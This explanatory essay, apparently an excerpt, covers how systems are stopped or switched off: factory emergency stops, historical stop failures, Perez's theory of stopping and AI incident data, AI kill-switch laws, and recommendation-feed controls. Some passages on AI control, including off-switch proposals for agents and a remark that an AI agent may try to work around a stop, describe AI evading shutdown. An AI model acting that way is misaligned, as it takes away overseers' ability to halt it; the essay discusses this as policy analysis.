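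Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that fail these requirements, as a further safeguard if training does not make them do what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the two approaches, so that an agent both learns from what people tell it and lacks certain preferences. For everyday use, an off switch is safer if the agent obeys it without weighing the evidence, although the agent will then also stop when the person pressing the switch is wrong.

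## Stop: bringing a running system to a safe state

Factory machines have long had a stop button that works whether or not there is a good reason to press it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard on emergency stops, requires a design in which nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This is reasonable only if stopping never makes matters worse, which takes careful engineering on many machines.

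### The emergency stop on a factory machine

Suppose a worker is clearing a jam on a packaging line when the belt starts to move, and a colleague sees it. Under the standard, the colleague must be able to stop the dangerous movement with a single action, such as hitting a button or pulling a cord. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it takes priority over the machine's other functions. But it must not interfere with functions that protect people, such as fire suppression or the release of someone who is trapped.

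The stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, usually by twisting or pulling the button back out. Until then, start commands have no effect on the stopped machinery. Resetting must not start the machine either; that takes a separate command. So if another worker finds the line stopped and pulls out the button, the belt does not start moving while someone's hand is still under it. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, could start again by itself.

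An emergency stop button normally has to stop the whole machine. The ISO standard allows smaller zones where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily, but people must then be able to tell which zone each button covers. The standard also forbids designers to use the emergency stop as a substitute for guards, since it works only after someone has noticed the danger. The emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start either.

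#### Three ways of stopping

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. The standard, as quoted by the motor manufacturer JVL, calls this an "uncontrolled stop" because nothing then controls how the machine slows down. A category 1 stop uses the power to halt the machine, then cuts the power. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for an industrial robot controller, the robot brakes with its own motors for about one second before the power goes off.

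A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm that keeps to its planned path while it slows and then stays powered. This is convenient for a pause, but wenglor's *Stop Category* says a category 2 stop is only for changing the operating mode, not for emergencies. A motor that still has power could move again if its controller failed.

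Category 0 is the simplest of the three and does not rely on a working controller to slow the machine, but it can be the wrong choice. On a surface grinder, for example, an electromagnet called a magnetic chuck holds a steel block in place under a spinning wheel. If the emergency stop cut all power, the magnet could release the block while the wheel was still turning, and the wheel could throw the block across the workshop.

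The wheel would also take longer to stop, because the motor could no longer brake it. Suppose it spins at 1,500 turns a minute and takes 30 seconds to coast to a halt. If it slows steadily, it makes another 375 turns, compared with about 12 if the motor brakes it in one second. The wheel should therefore have a category 1 stop, with the magnet on throughout. ISO lists magnetic chucks and braking devices as equipment that may have to keep running, so a grinder in a safe state may still be drawing power. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists other machines that need a controlled stop, including printing presses and mills that hold metal sheet under high tension.

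#### Halted but not safe

A system can also be stationary but unsafe. Oren Perez describes such a case in *The Law of Stop* (2026). On 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

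Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure gradually leaked away, and the train rolled downhill, derailed in the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Shutting down the engine was the right response to the fire, but the engine had also been keeping the train safely stopped. Canada's transport ministry then ordered railways not to leave locomotives unattended on a main line while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

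### Stopping when a person lets go

A machine with a hold-to-run control runs only while a person holds the control. Unlike an emergency stop, this doesn't depend on someone noticing a danger and deciding to act. Many lawnmowers have a hold-to-run bar on the handle, so the mower stops if the user trips, faints or runs away. The phone button for moving a Tesla remotely works the same way.

A hold-to-run control stops the machine when the person lets go, but a frightened person may grip harder instead. Handheld controllers for industrial robots therefore often have a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, and it stops if the person releases the switch or squeezes it hard. Holding a control is also tiring, which tempts people to tape it down. Hold-to-run controls are no use on machines meant to run unattended.

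Railways once applied a similar rule to communication. According to Perez, the crew of a stalled train had to walk back along the line and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed with caution. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, if no signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal.

Some researchers now propose something similar for AI, with processors that stop working unless somebody periodically renews their authorisation. As Perez points out, the value of such a scheme depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. If developers could renew the authorisation themselves, a dangerous system would keep running for as long as its developer saw no problem.

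### Three stops that failed in use

#### A button that had to be held

On 28 August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer was driving a borrowed Lexus ES 350 near San Diego when the accelerator stuck, apparently because a floor mat made for another model had trapped the pedal. The car reached more than 100 miles an hour (160 km/h) and crashed, killing him and three members of his family. It had a start button instead of a key, and a short press did nothing while the car was moving. To switch off the engine, a driver had to hold the button down for about three seconds.

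The delay was meant to stop someone from cutting the engine on a motorway by knocking the button accidentally. But a driver is unlikely to work this out in an emergency. A frightened person may jab at the button, see that the engine is still running and conclude that the button does not work. At 100 miles an hour, the car covers about 134 metres in three seconds. Nobody knows whether the officer tried the button, and shifting into neutral was another possible escape, so the crash does not prove that a quicker button would have saved the family.

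The engineering association SAE International published a recommended practice for keyless ignitions in 2011. That December, NHTSA proposed a rule under which holding the button for half a second would stop the engine. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, also made later models respond to several short presses in quick succession. This is a good solution because a panicking driver is likely to press the button repeatedly anyway, while a single accidental press still leaves the engine on.

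#### A passenger without a brake

In January 2025, news outlets reported that a Waymo robotaxi taking Mike Johns to catch a flight in Arizona had begun driving in circles around a car park. Johns spoke to the company's support line from inside the moving car, but the support worker could not take over the driving and asked him to use the app. Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes, and nobody was hurt.

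Waymo's passengers can ask the car to pull over, in the app or on a screen, and the car then looks for a place to stop. Letting a passenger halt the car instantly in fast traffic would be dangerous. But the request, like a press of the Escape key, works only if the software causing the trouble responds to it, and only passengers who know about the option can use it.

Railways had to make the same choice. On current British trains, Perez explains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, passengers at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage. They saw little response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers.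 If a stop must be delayed for safety, people need an immediate sign that their request has been received, or they may look for a more dangerous way out.

#### A button nobody pressed

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows people passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

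Some passers-by tried to help, so indifference cannot be the whole explanation. They may not have noticed the button, realised what was holding him, or thought they were allowed to use it. The video cannot show which. The transit authority later ran a campaign telling riders to press the button. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The faster response is encouraging, but it is only one incident, and wide reporting of the earlier death may also have contributed.

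Making a button easier to notice can also invite misuse. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest gently over up to 60 inches (1.5 metres), but the emergency stop was abrupt. A gentler emergency stop would make false alarms less harmful, but it would keep pulling on trapped clothing for slightly longer.

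### Perez's theory of stopping

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of what is needed to stop a dangerous system. Institutions also have to settle who may use it and when. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people interrupt, where, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to interrupt it?
- What evidence justifies an interruption?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

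One of Perez's scenarios shows why authority matters. An AI agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who can't stop it without an account. Perez proposes that the law should require physical equipment run by an agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or technical knowledge.

He then distinguishes four types of stop according to how they answer these questions.

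| Type | Example | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond fixed thresholds | Experts' and officials' |
| Networked | Railway | A train, with effects on others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can also order a stop | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
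| Distributed | AI agents | Separate parts of the system | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Mostly the firm's own assessment | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

Automatic systems shut down a chemical plant in stages when a measurement crosses a threshold, because the plant holds hot, pressurised or reacting material and an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent. But people still have to interpret some of the warnings. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with a liquid they believed was mostly water. The pressure came from a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

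Workers who notice a danger in a plant often lack the authority to shut it down. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. This leaves the decision with someone who knows the safe shutdown sequence, while giving other workers a recognised way to prompt it.

An AI agent is harder to stop than an escalator because several companies may each control a part of it. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the model prevents new output, but a payment instruction it has already sent may still go through. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to other programs, and somebody could restart the agent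 on another machine. The agent may also try to work around a stop.

Perez acknowledges that real systems do not always fit one type. A robotaxi resembles an escalator to its passenger, but it shares the road with other traffic like a train and depends on remote servers like an AI agent. The theory still helps locate a failure. The Lexus's off switch was too slow and too obscure, while the robotaxi's passenger lacked direct authority over its brakes.

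The Somerville case shows a gap in the four questions. The escalator had a working button that anyone could press without expertise, and the danger was visible, yet nobody pressed it for over twenty minutes. Perez treats such failures of decision separately. He cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Training and rehearsal may help, and so may a system that stops itself before it calls a person.

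### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez analysed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The version he used, from May 2026, contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them and applied the rules to the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

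Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident by what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements partly by his own judgement and partly by rules he had fixed in advance. Where no other rule applied, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, private organisations made 76 by their own decision, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting off the system. Only the remaining 32, about 13 per cent of the stops and under 3 per cent of all the incidents, fit the popular idea of a kill switch, because a technical mechanism inside the system halted it as the harm was happening.

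The 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of attempts to stop AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a system that somebody stopped before it did any harm is less likely to be in it. Many incidents also involve no running process that a stop button could usefully interrupt. A fake video, for example, keeps circulating after the program that made it has been switched off.

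The boundary between a stop and a later response is also hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Perez counts this as a stop. A shopping centre withdrew its security robots within days of one colliding with a child. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete, although the same could be said of the pedestrian's death.

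#### What was missing

Perez also asked why the 972 systems kept running. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible but something was missing. He classified what was missing as legal or institutional in 506 of these, where the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

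The balance was reversed for physical harm. The missing element was technical in 51 of the 64 cases that lacked one, and in 30 of the 35 that involved systems acting autonomously over several steps. For such systems, a new law giving somebody the power to order a stop would not be enough, because the system would also need a mechanism to carry out the order.

The finding that most cases overall are legal gaps is less certain than the count of stops. Perez's rules automatically classed harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. This rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to about 41 per cent. Neither label is obviously wrong, because a platform can delete a deepfake on request but cannot reliably recognise every one in advance.

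In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most incidents involved no stop still holds, because it was true of 83 per cent of the incidents that both models had coded identically.

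Unexpectedly, people stopped 32 per cent of the most autonomous systems, compared with 18 per cent of those with no autonomy. People may be quicker to stop machines that act by themselves, or those machines may do more alarming things. Perez's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and autonomy was harder for the models to classify than the type of stop.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under paragraph 4(e), the person overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under paragraph 4(d), the person must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse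 its output.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The two paragraphs cover stopping, overriding and reversing, which are three of the four kinds of escape. But reversing an output may not undo its effects. An employer can reverse an automated rejection, but this won't help the applicant if someone else has already taken the job. The Act also doesn't define "safe state". A hiring program can simply stop making decisions, but an AI system controlling a chemical process would need a shutdown sequence.

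Perez finds that the Act does more to ensure that a stop button exists than to ensure that someone uses it. The supplier must build in a way to stop the system, and a business using the system must suspend it if the business has reason to think it presents a risk. The business may have to rely on the supplier's instructions to recognise that risk. Public authorities can take a system off the market, but the Act does not give them the power to press the stop button.

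South Korea gives that power to the government. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt protective measures such as a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. It is also unclear which agency head should act in an emergency, because they all have the power.

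#### Stopping a model in the United States

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, when the government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order came after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, much as a factory without separate stop zones has to shut down the whole plant. The company then trained a filter to block the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages until 1 July.

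In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a specific pattern of use, or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a defined type of incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Congress had not enacted the bill when Perez completed his survey in October 2026.

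The range of measures is an advantage because the government could suspend one dangerous use without withdrawing the model from everybody. The bill would also require companies to preserve the model and its operating records, which investigators would need. But it does not specify the sequence of measures, how long an order would last or when the company could resume.

#### Seven instruments out of forty

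Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. They are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four mainly concern stopping a service or its use. For example, the California law requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

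The count of seven in forty somewhat understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and treating these as one would make the count seven in 28. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which do not bind anyone in the way a law does. Perez left out rules for particular activities, such as vehicle codes, although these can be powerful. In 2023, for example, California suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless taxis after one dragged a pedestrian.

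None of the forty specifies who may authorise an AI system to resume after a stop, or on what evidence. Other fields have rules for restarting. ISO's emergency stop standard requires one deliberate action to reset the machine and another to start it. When the FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX, it required every aircraft to receive the specified corrections before flying again.

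## Disengagement: switching off a recommendation feed

Facebook and Instagram users could switch from the personalised recommendation feed to a simpler one, but the personalised feed came back when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta, which owns both services, to keep users' choice of feed in place.

Switching off a feed is more complicated than switching off a parking assistant, because feeds have many controls and most of them leave the recommending program running.

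### Where each control acts

A recommendation feed is a list of posts or videos that a program selects and orders for one person. The program gathers candidates, predicts how the person will respond to each, and puts those with the best predicted response at the top. Its predictions draw on explicit signals, such as a like or a follow, and on implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video before scrolling on. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice to users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

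| Control | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| "Not interested", dislike | Adds a negative signal to the predictions |
| "Don't recommend channel" | Should remove one source from the candidates |
| Deleting watch history | Removes some of the data behind the predictions |
| Resetting the feed | Discards the earlier personalisation and starts again |
| Turning off autoplay | Stops the next video from starting by itself, but leaves the ranking alone |
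| Chronological or other unprofiled feed | Replaces the personalised ranking |

This account is simplified because platforms publish little about how much weight they give each signal. Turning off autoplay and choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling are true disengagement, because they stop a feature from acting. With the other controls, the user asks a system that is still running to do something different, and cannot see how much the request affects what it does.

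A control can fail by hardly changing the recommendations, or by changing them only until the user does something else.

### Do the buttons change the recommendations?

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested four of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal for each of four groups: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". For the control group, it sent nothing.

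Mozilla then compared the videos that each person had rejected with those that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged how similar the two videos were in about 40,000 pairs. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* gives the example of someone who rejects an anti-vaccine video. Another anti-vaccine video would count as a bad recommendation, but a cat video would not.

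According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent. "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

Bad recommendations were uncommon even in the control group, at about 2.3 per cent of pairs in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. A 43 per cent cut would bring that down to roughly 1.3 per cent, but the two figures do not combine exactly because Mozilla calculated the 43 per cent from pairs that its software had picked out for review. A rate per pair can also understate the nuisance. If someone has rejected fifty videos, every new recommendation has fifty chances to resemble one. A person trying to avoid footage of war may find even an occasional failure distressing.

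With "Don't recommend channel", the share of pairs in which the new video came from the rejected channel fell only from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent, although this should be the easiest instruction to follow because it names a source and requires no guess about taste. Mozilla could not rule out that some volunteers had gone back to the channel through a search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

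YouTube rejected the criticism, saying that Mozilla's method did not account for how the controls actually work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. This objection is somewhat convincing for "Dislike" and "Not interested", which might reasonably apply to a single video and not to everything like it. It is much weaker for a button that is supposed to stop YouTube from recommending a channel.

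#### Why a second audit found the opposite

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a far better result from "Not interested". Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the political right. Each account then repeatedly used one method to try to remove the topic. Clicking "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared on the homepage removed 88 per cent of those recommendations on average, more than any other method tested.

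Differences in how the accounts were used help to explain the gap between 88 and 11 per cent. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed the button on one topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers chose which videos to reject and carried on using YouTube, so some may have watched videos similar to ones they had rejected.

The 88 per cent also applies only to the homepage, whereas Mozilla's audit included the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues found that no method significantly reduced the unwanted topic there. Mozilla also found the buttons less effective there, and suggested that earlier feedback counts for less because the video being watched is such a strong sign of the viewer's current interest. A determined user can therefore clear a topic from the YouTube homepage, but pressing the button occasionally is unlikely to have much effect.

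#### TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's phone app in a similar way. Their main innovation was to clone accounts by sending TikTok a copy of one account's viewing history on behalf of several new ones. They could then make accounts with the same history behave differently and see what each behaviour changed.

The original accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in the feed. Between 38 and 45 per cent of the first 200 videos in their feeds were on the topic, compared with between 1.5 and 8.5 per cent for accounts that skipped everything. Resetting a feed is therefore unlikely to keep it neutral for long if the person's habits stay the same.

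In a first test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to clones that kept watching the topic, 16 per cent for clones that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for clones that marked it "Not interested". The last figure was indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. In fifteen further runs across the three topics, the "Not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five.

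So the button works, at least when a machine presses it every time. Kaplan and colleagues do not dismiss users who say it does nothing for them. People have several interests at once and are less persistent than a machine, and a statistically clear reduction may still be smaller than they wanted.

Users also have to find the "Not interested" button. On TikTok it is in the "Share" menu, or appears when the user presses and holds a video. On YouTube it is in a small menu beside each recommendation, and 44 per cent of the 300 American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know it existed. Of those who knew about it, 83 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations.

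Mozilla's volunteers who could see the extension's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among volunteers who gave feedback at most 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a statistically significant difference.

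### Does the choice last?

Kaplan and colleagues then had some TikTok clones start watching a topic again after 200 videos of rejecting it, while their twins kept rejecting it. They called it a relapse if the clone that resumed watching then received significantly more of the topic than its twin. This happened in eleven of fifteen runs where the clones had rejected the topic by skipping it, and in five of fifteen where they had used "Not interested".

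The explicit request therefore lasted better, though not reliably. The test does not show that requests on TikTok expire on their own, because the accounts had started watching the unwanted videos again. Someone who returns to cooking videos may like them again, but someone who is trying to give up gambling and watches a betting video late at night may want the earlier request to stand. A platform cannot tell these two people apart by viewing time. It could protect the second by keeping a deliberate request in force until the user withdraws it, but the first would then need an easy way to do so.

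Mozilla found that the effect of YouTube's feedback buttons did not change significantly over time, and bad recommendations became less common as the weeks passed. Yet many of its volunteers believed that the effect wore off. "Eventually it always comes back," one of them wrote. They may have thought so because the buttons were weak all along, stopping fewer than half of the unwanted videos.

#### The Dutch case against Meta

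Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed regardless of what they watched. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator about this in April 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure because a Dutch parliamentary election was due in October.

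The case rested on three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 25 prohibits designs that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several recommendation options, the article's third paragraph also requires a directly and easily accessible way for users to select and change their preferred one. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests.

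Meta offered an option to switch off the recommendation feed. According to the claimant, Bits of Freedom (2025), the company had hidden this option behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

On 2 October 2025 the court ruled against Meta. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. People choose the unprofiled feed deliberately, and they do not deliberately undo that choice by moving to another section of the app. The court said that making them choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. None of the three articles states how long a choice must last. The court inferred that it must persist, because the duty to let people select a preferred option would mean little if the selection disappeared a minute later.

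According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the judges ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option easy to reach in each part of the apps, and to keep it on when the user moved around the apps or reopened them. The personalised feed remained the default, so people who liked it did not have to do anything.

AFP's *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline* (2025) reports that the court gave Meta two weeks to make the changes. Meta argued that they would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri goes too far in concluding from these two arguments that the company did not intend to comply at all, since lawyers often make inconsistent arguments. Meta's later actions are better evidence of its intentions. After an extension to the end of December, it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and in half the shortest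 time it had said it needed. Around 4 per cent of users still had the old version until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs.

Meta also appealed. It said that it had already made substantial changes and that the matter belonged to the European Commission and European regulators, not to national courts (Agence Europe, *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*). The day before the hearing, it withdrew all but its procedural objections, chiefly that the case had not been urgent, so the judges had little occasion to test the lower court's reading of the DSA. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom (2026) welcomed the decision as preserving users' freedom of choice. Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law.

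The ruling is provisional and covers only users in the Netherlands. When Fabbri wrote in July 2026, the Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, had not issued an interpretation of Article 27(3). In August 2025 it had invited bids for research into how often people use such controls. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. A company can respond to preliminary findings but does not have to change anything because of them.

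### What happens when people leave

Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. With autoplay off, it plays only when the viewer presses the "Next Episode" button. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect of turning autoplay off with 76 regular viewers in the United States, half of whom did so for between 10 and 17 days. The researchers compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months, using the other half as a control for changes unrelated to autoplay.

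Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and shortened each session by 17 minutes. The gap between programmes grew by about 24 seconds, which cannot account for the lost viewing because it would take more than fifty such increases to add up to 21 minutes. People probably used the pause to decide whether they wanted another episode, and sometimes chose to stop watching.

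The participants knew which setting they had, and some may have watched less because they guessed the purpose of the study. All of them had left autoplay on until then, so the result may not apply to people who seek out the setting on their own. The setting takes some effort to find because Netflix put it in the account settings of its website, while 92 per cent of the participants usually watched on a smart television.

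Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, both of which the usual ranking had apparently limited. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

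A 2023 experiment on X suggests one reason why switching off the algorithmic feed may change so little. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right. Switching the other way had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and because people kept following these accounts after the switch, their posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

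Switching off a feed therefore prevents further effects but does not reverse earlier ones. The Netflix viewers spent less time watching from the day they changed the setting. The users of X still had a list of followed accounts that the algorithm had influenced, and they would have had to go through it themselves to undo that influence. Choosing an unprofiled feed also does not necessarily delete the platform's profile of the user, so the personalised feed can use that profile again if the user returns.

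### When "off" should expire

The Dutch ruling suggests that once a person has switched something off, it should stay off until they switch it on again, although applying this rule to lorries could kill people.

Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off the automatic emergency brake to avoid needless braking, then forget to switch it back on. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, reports that drivers regularly switch it off so that they can follow the vehicle in front more closely (ETSC, 2022). German investigators had found that the system was off in some collisions involving new lorries. In response, a revised United Nations rule lets drivers switch it off for only 15 minutes, after which it switches back on automatically. The rule applies to new types of vehicle from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028, according to the German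 Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Emergency braking systems*.

The time limit is reasonable only if drivers rarely need automatic braking off for longer. Tests by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute found no false warnings or false braking on motorways, apart from a few cases at construction sites. At 80 km/h a lorry covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes, which is enough to get past most roadworks.

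In a German survey of more than 500 lorry drivers, described in ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), 5 per cent said they disabled emergency braking, compared with 56 per cent for lane keeping. Some may not have admitted disabling emergency braking. The answers also suggest that careless drivers are only part of the problem, since 53 per cent found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and about 32 per cent had received no instruction in using the systems.

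Intelligent speed assistance, which all new cars in the European Union must have, warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or helps them to keep to it. The driver can always override it. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* explains that the driver can also switch it off, but it turns on again the next time the car starts.

Both systems bring back something a person has deliberately switched off, as Meta did. The best justification is that other people bear the risk when it is off. The law behind speed assistance, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), mentions the protection of "vulnerable road users" in its title. A pedestrian has no say in whether a driver turns the system off, whereas someone who reads Instagram posts in date order mainly affects themselves.

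People are also more likely to forget that they have switched off a safety system than a recommendation feed. A warning light shows that a lorry's emergency brake is off, but the lorry drives as usual until the driver needs the brake. An unprofiled feed shows different posts, so its user constantly sees the effect of the choice and can reverse it at any time. The lorry driver's reason for switching off the brake, such as a slip road or a construction site, has also usually passed within minutes, while a dislike of personalised recommendations persists after someone closes the app.

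How often a person has to repeat the choice also matters. Pressing a button once per journey is a small burden in return for protecting other people. Someone who opens Instagram twenty times a day would have had to choose at least twenty times, and more if they moved between its sections.

A feed's effects on other people, which Meta might cite, do not justify returning users to profiling without asking them. The Dutch court stressed the importance of free access to information in an election, and the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment contained more untrustworthy material. That is a reason to keep such material out of the unprofiled feed as well.

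Making an "off" setting expire has drawbacks even where it is justified. A driver who finds speed assistance irritating may learn to switch it off at every start without thinking, just as people learn to click through warnings. The European Union will be able to see whether this happens, because the rules in EUR-Lex (2023) require manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system off, and how often they override it. It will not be able to tell from these figures alone whether the drivers wanted to speed or the car had misread a sign.

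Herrmann proposes that if drivers interrupt the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change it so that they have less need to switch it off. The assistant could use location data to suspend itself at those places, with a clear warning in the cab, and then resume. This would suit drivers who want to avoid needless braking, but it would not address those who want to drive too close to the vehicle ahead.

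### Is the feed dishonest?

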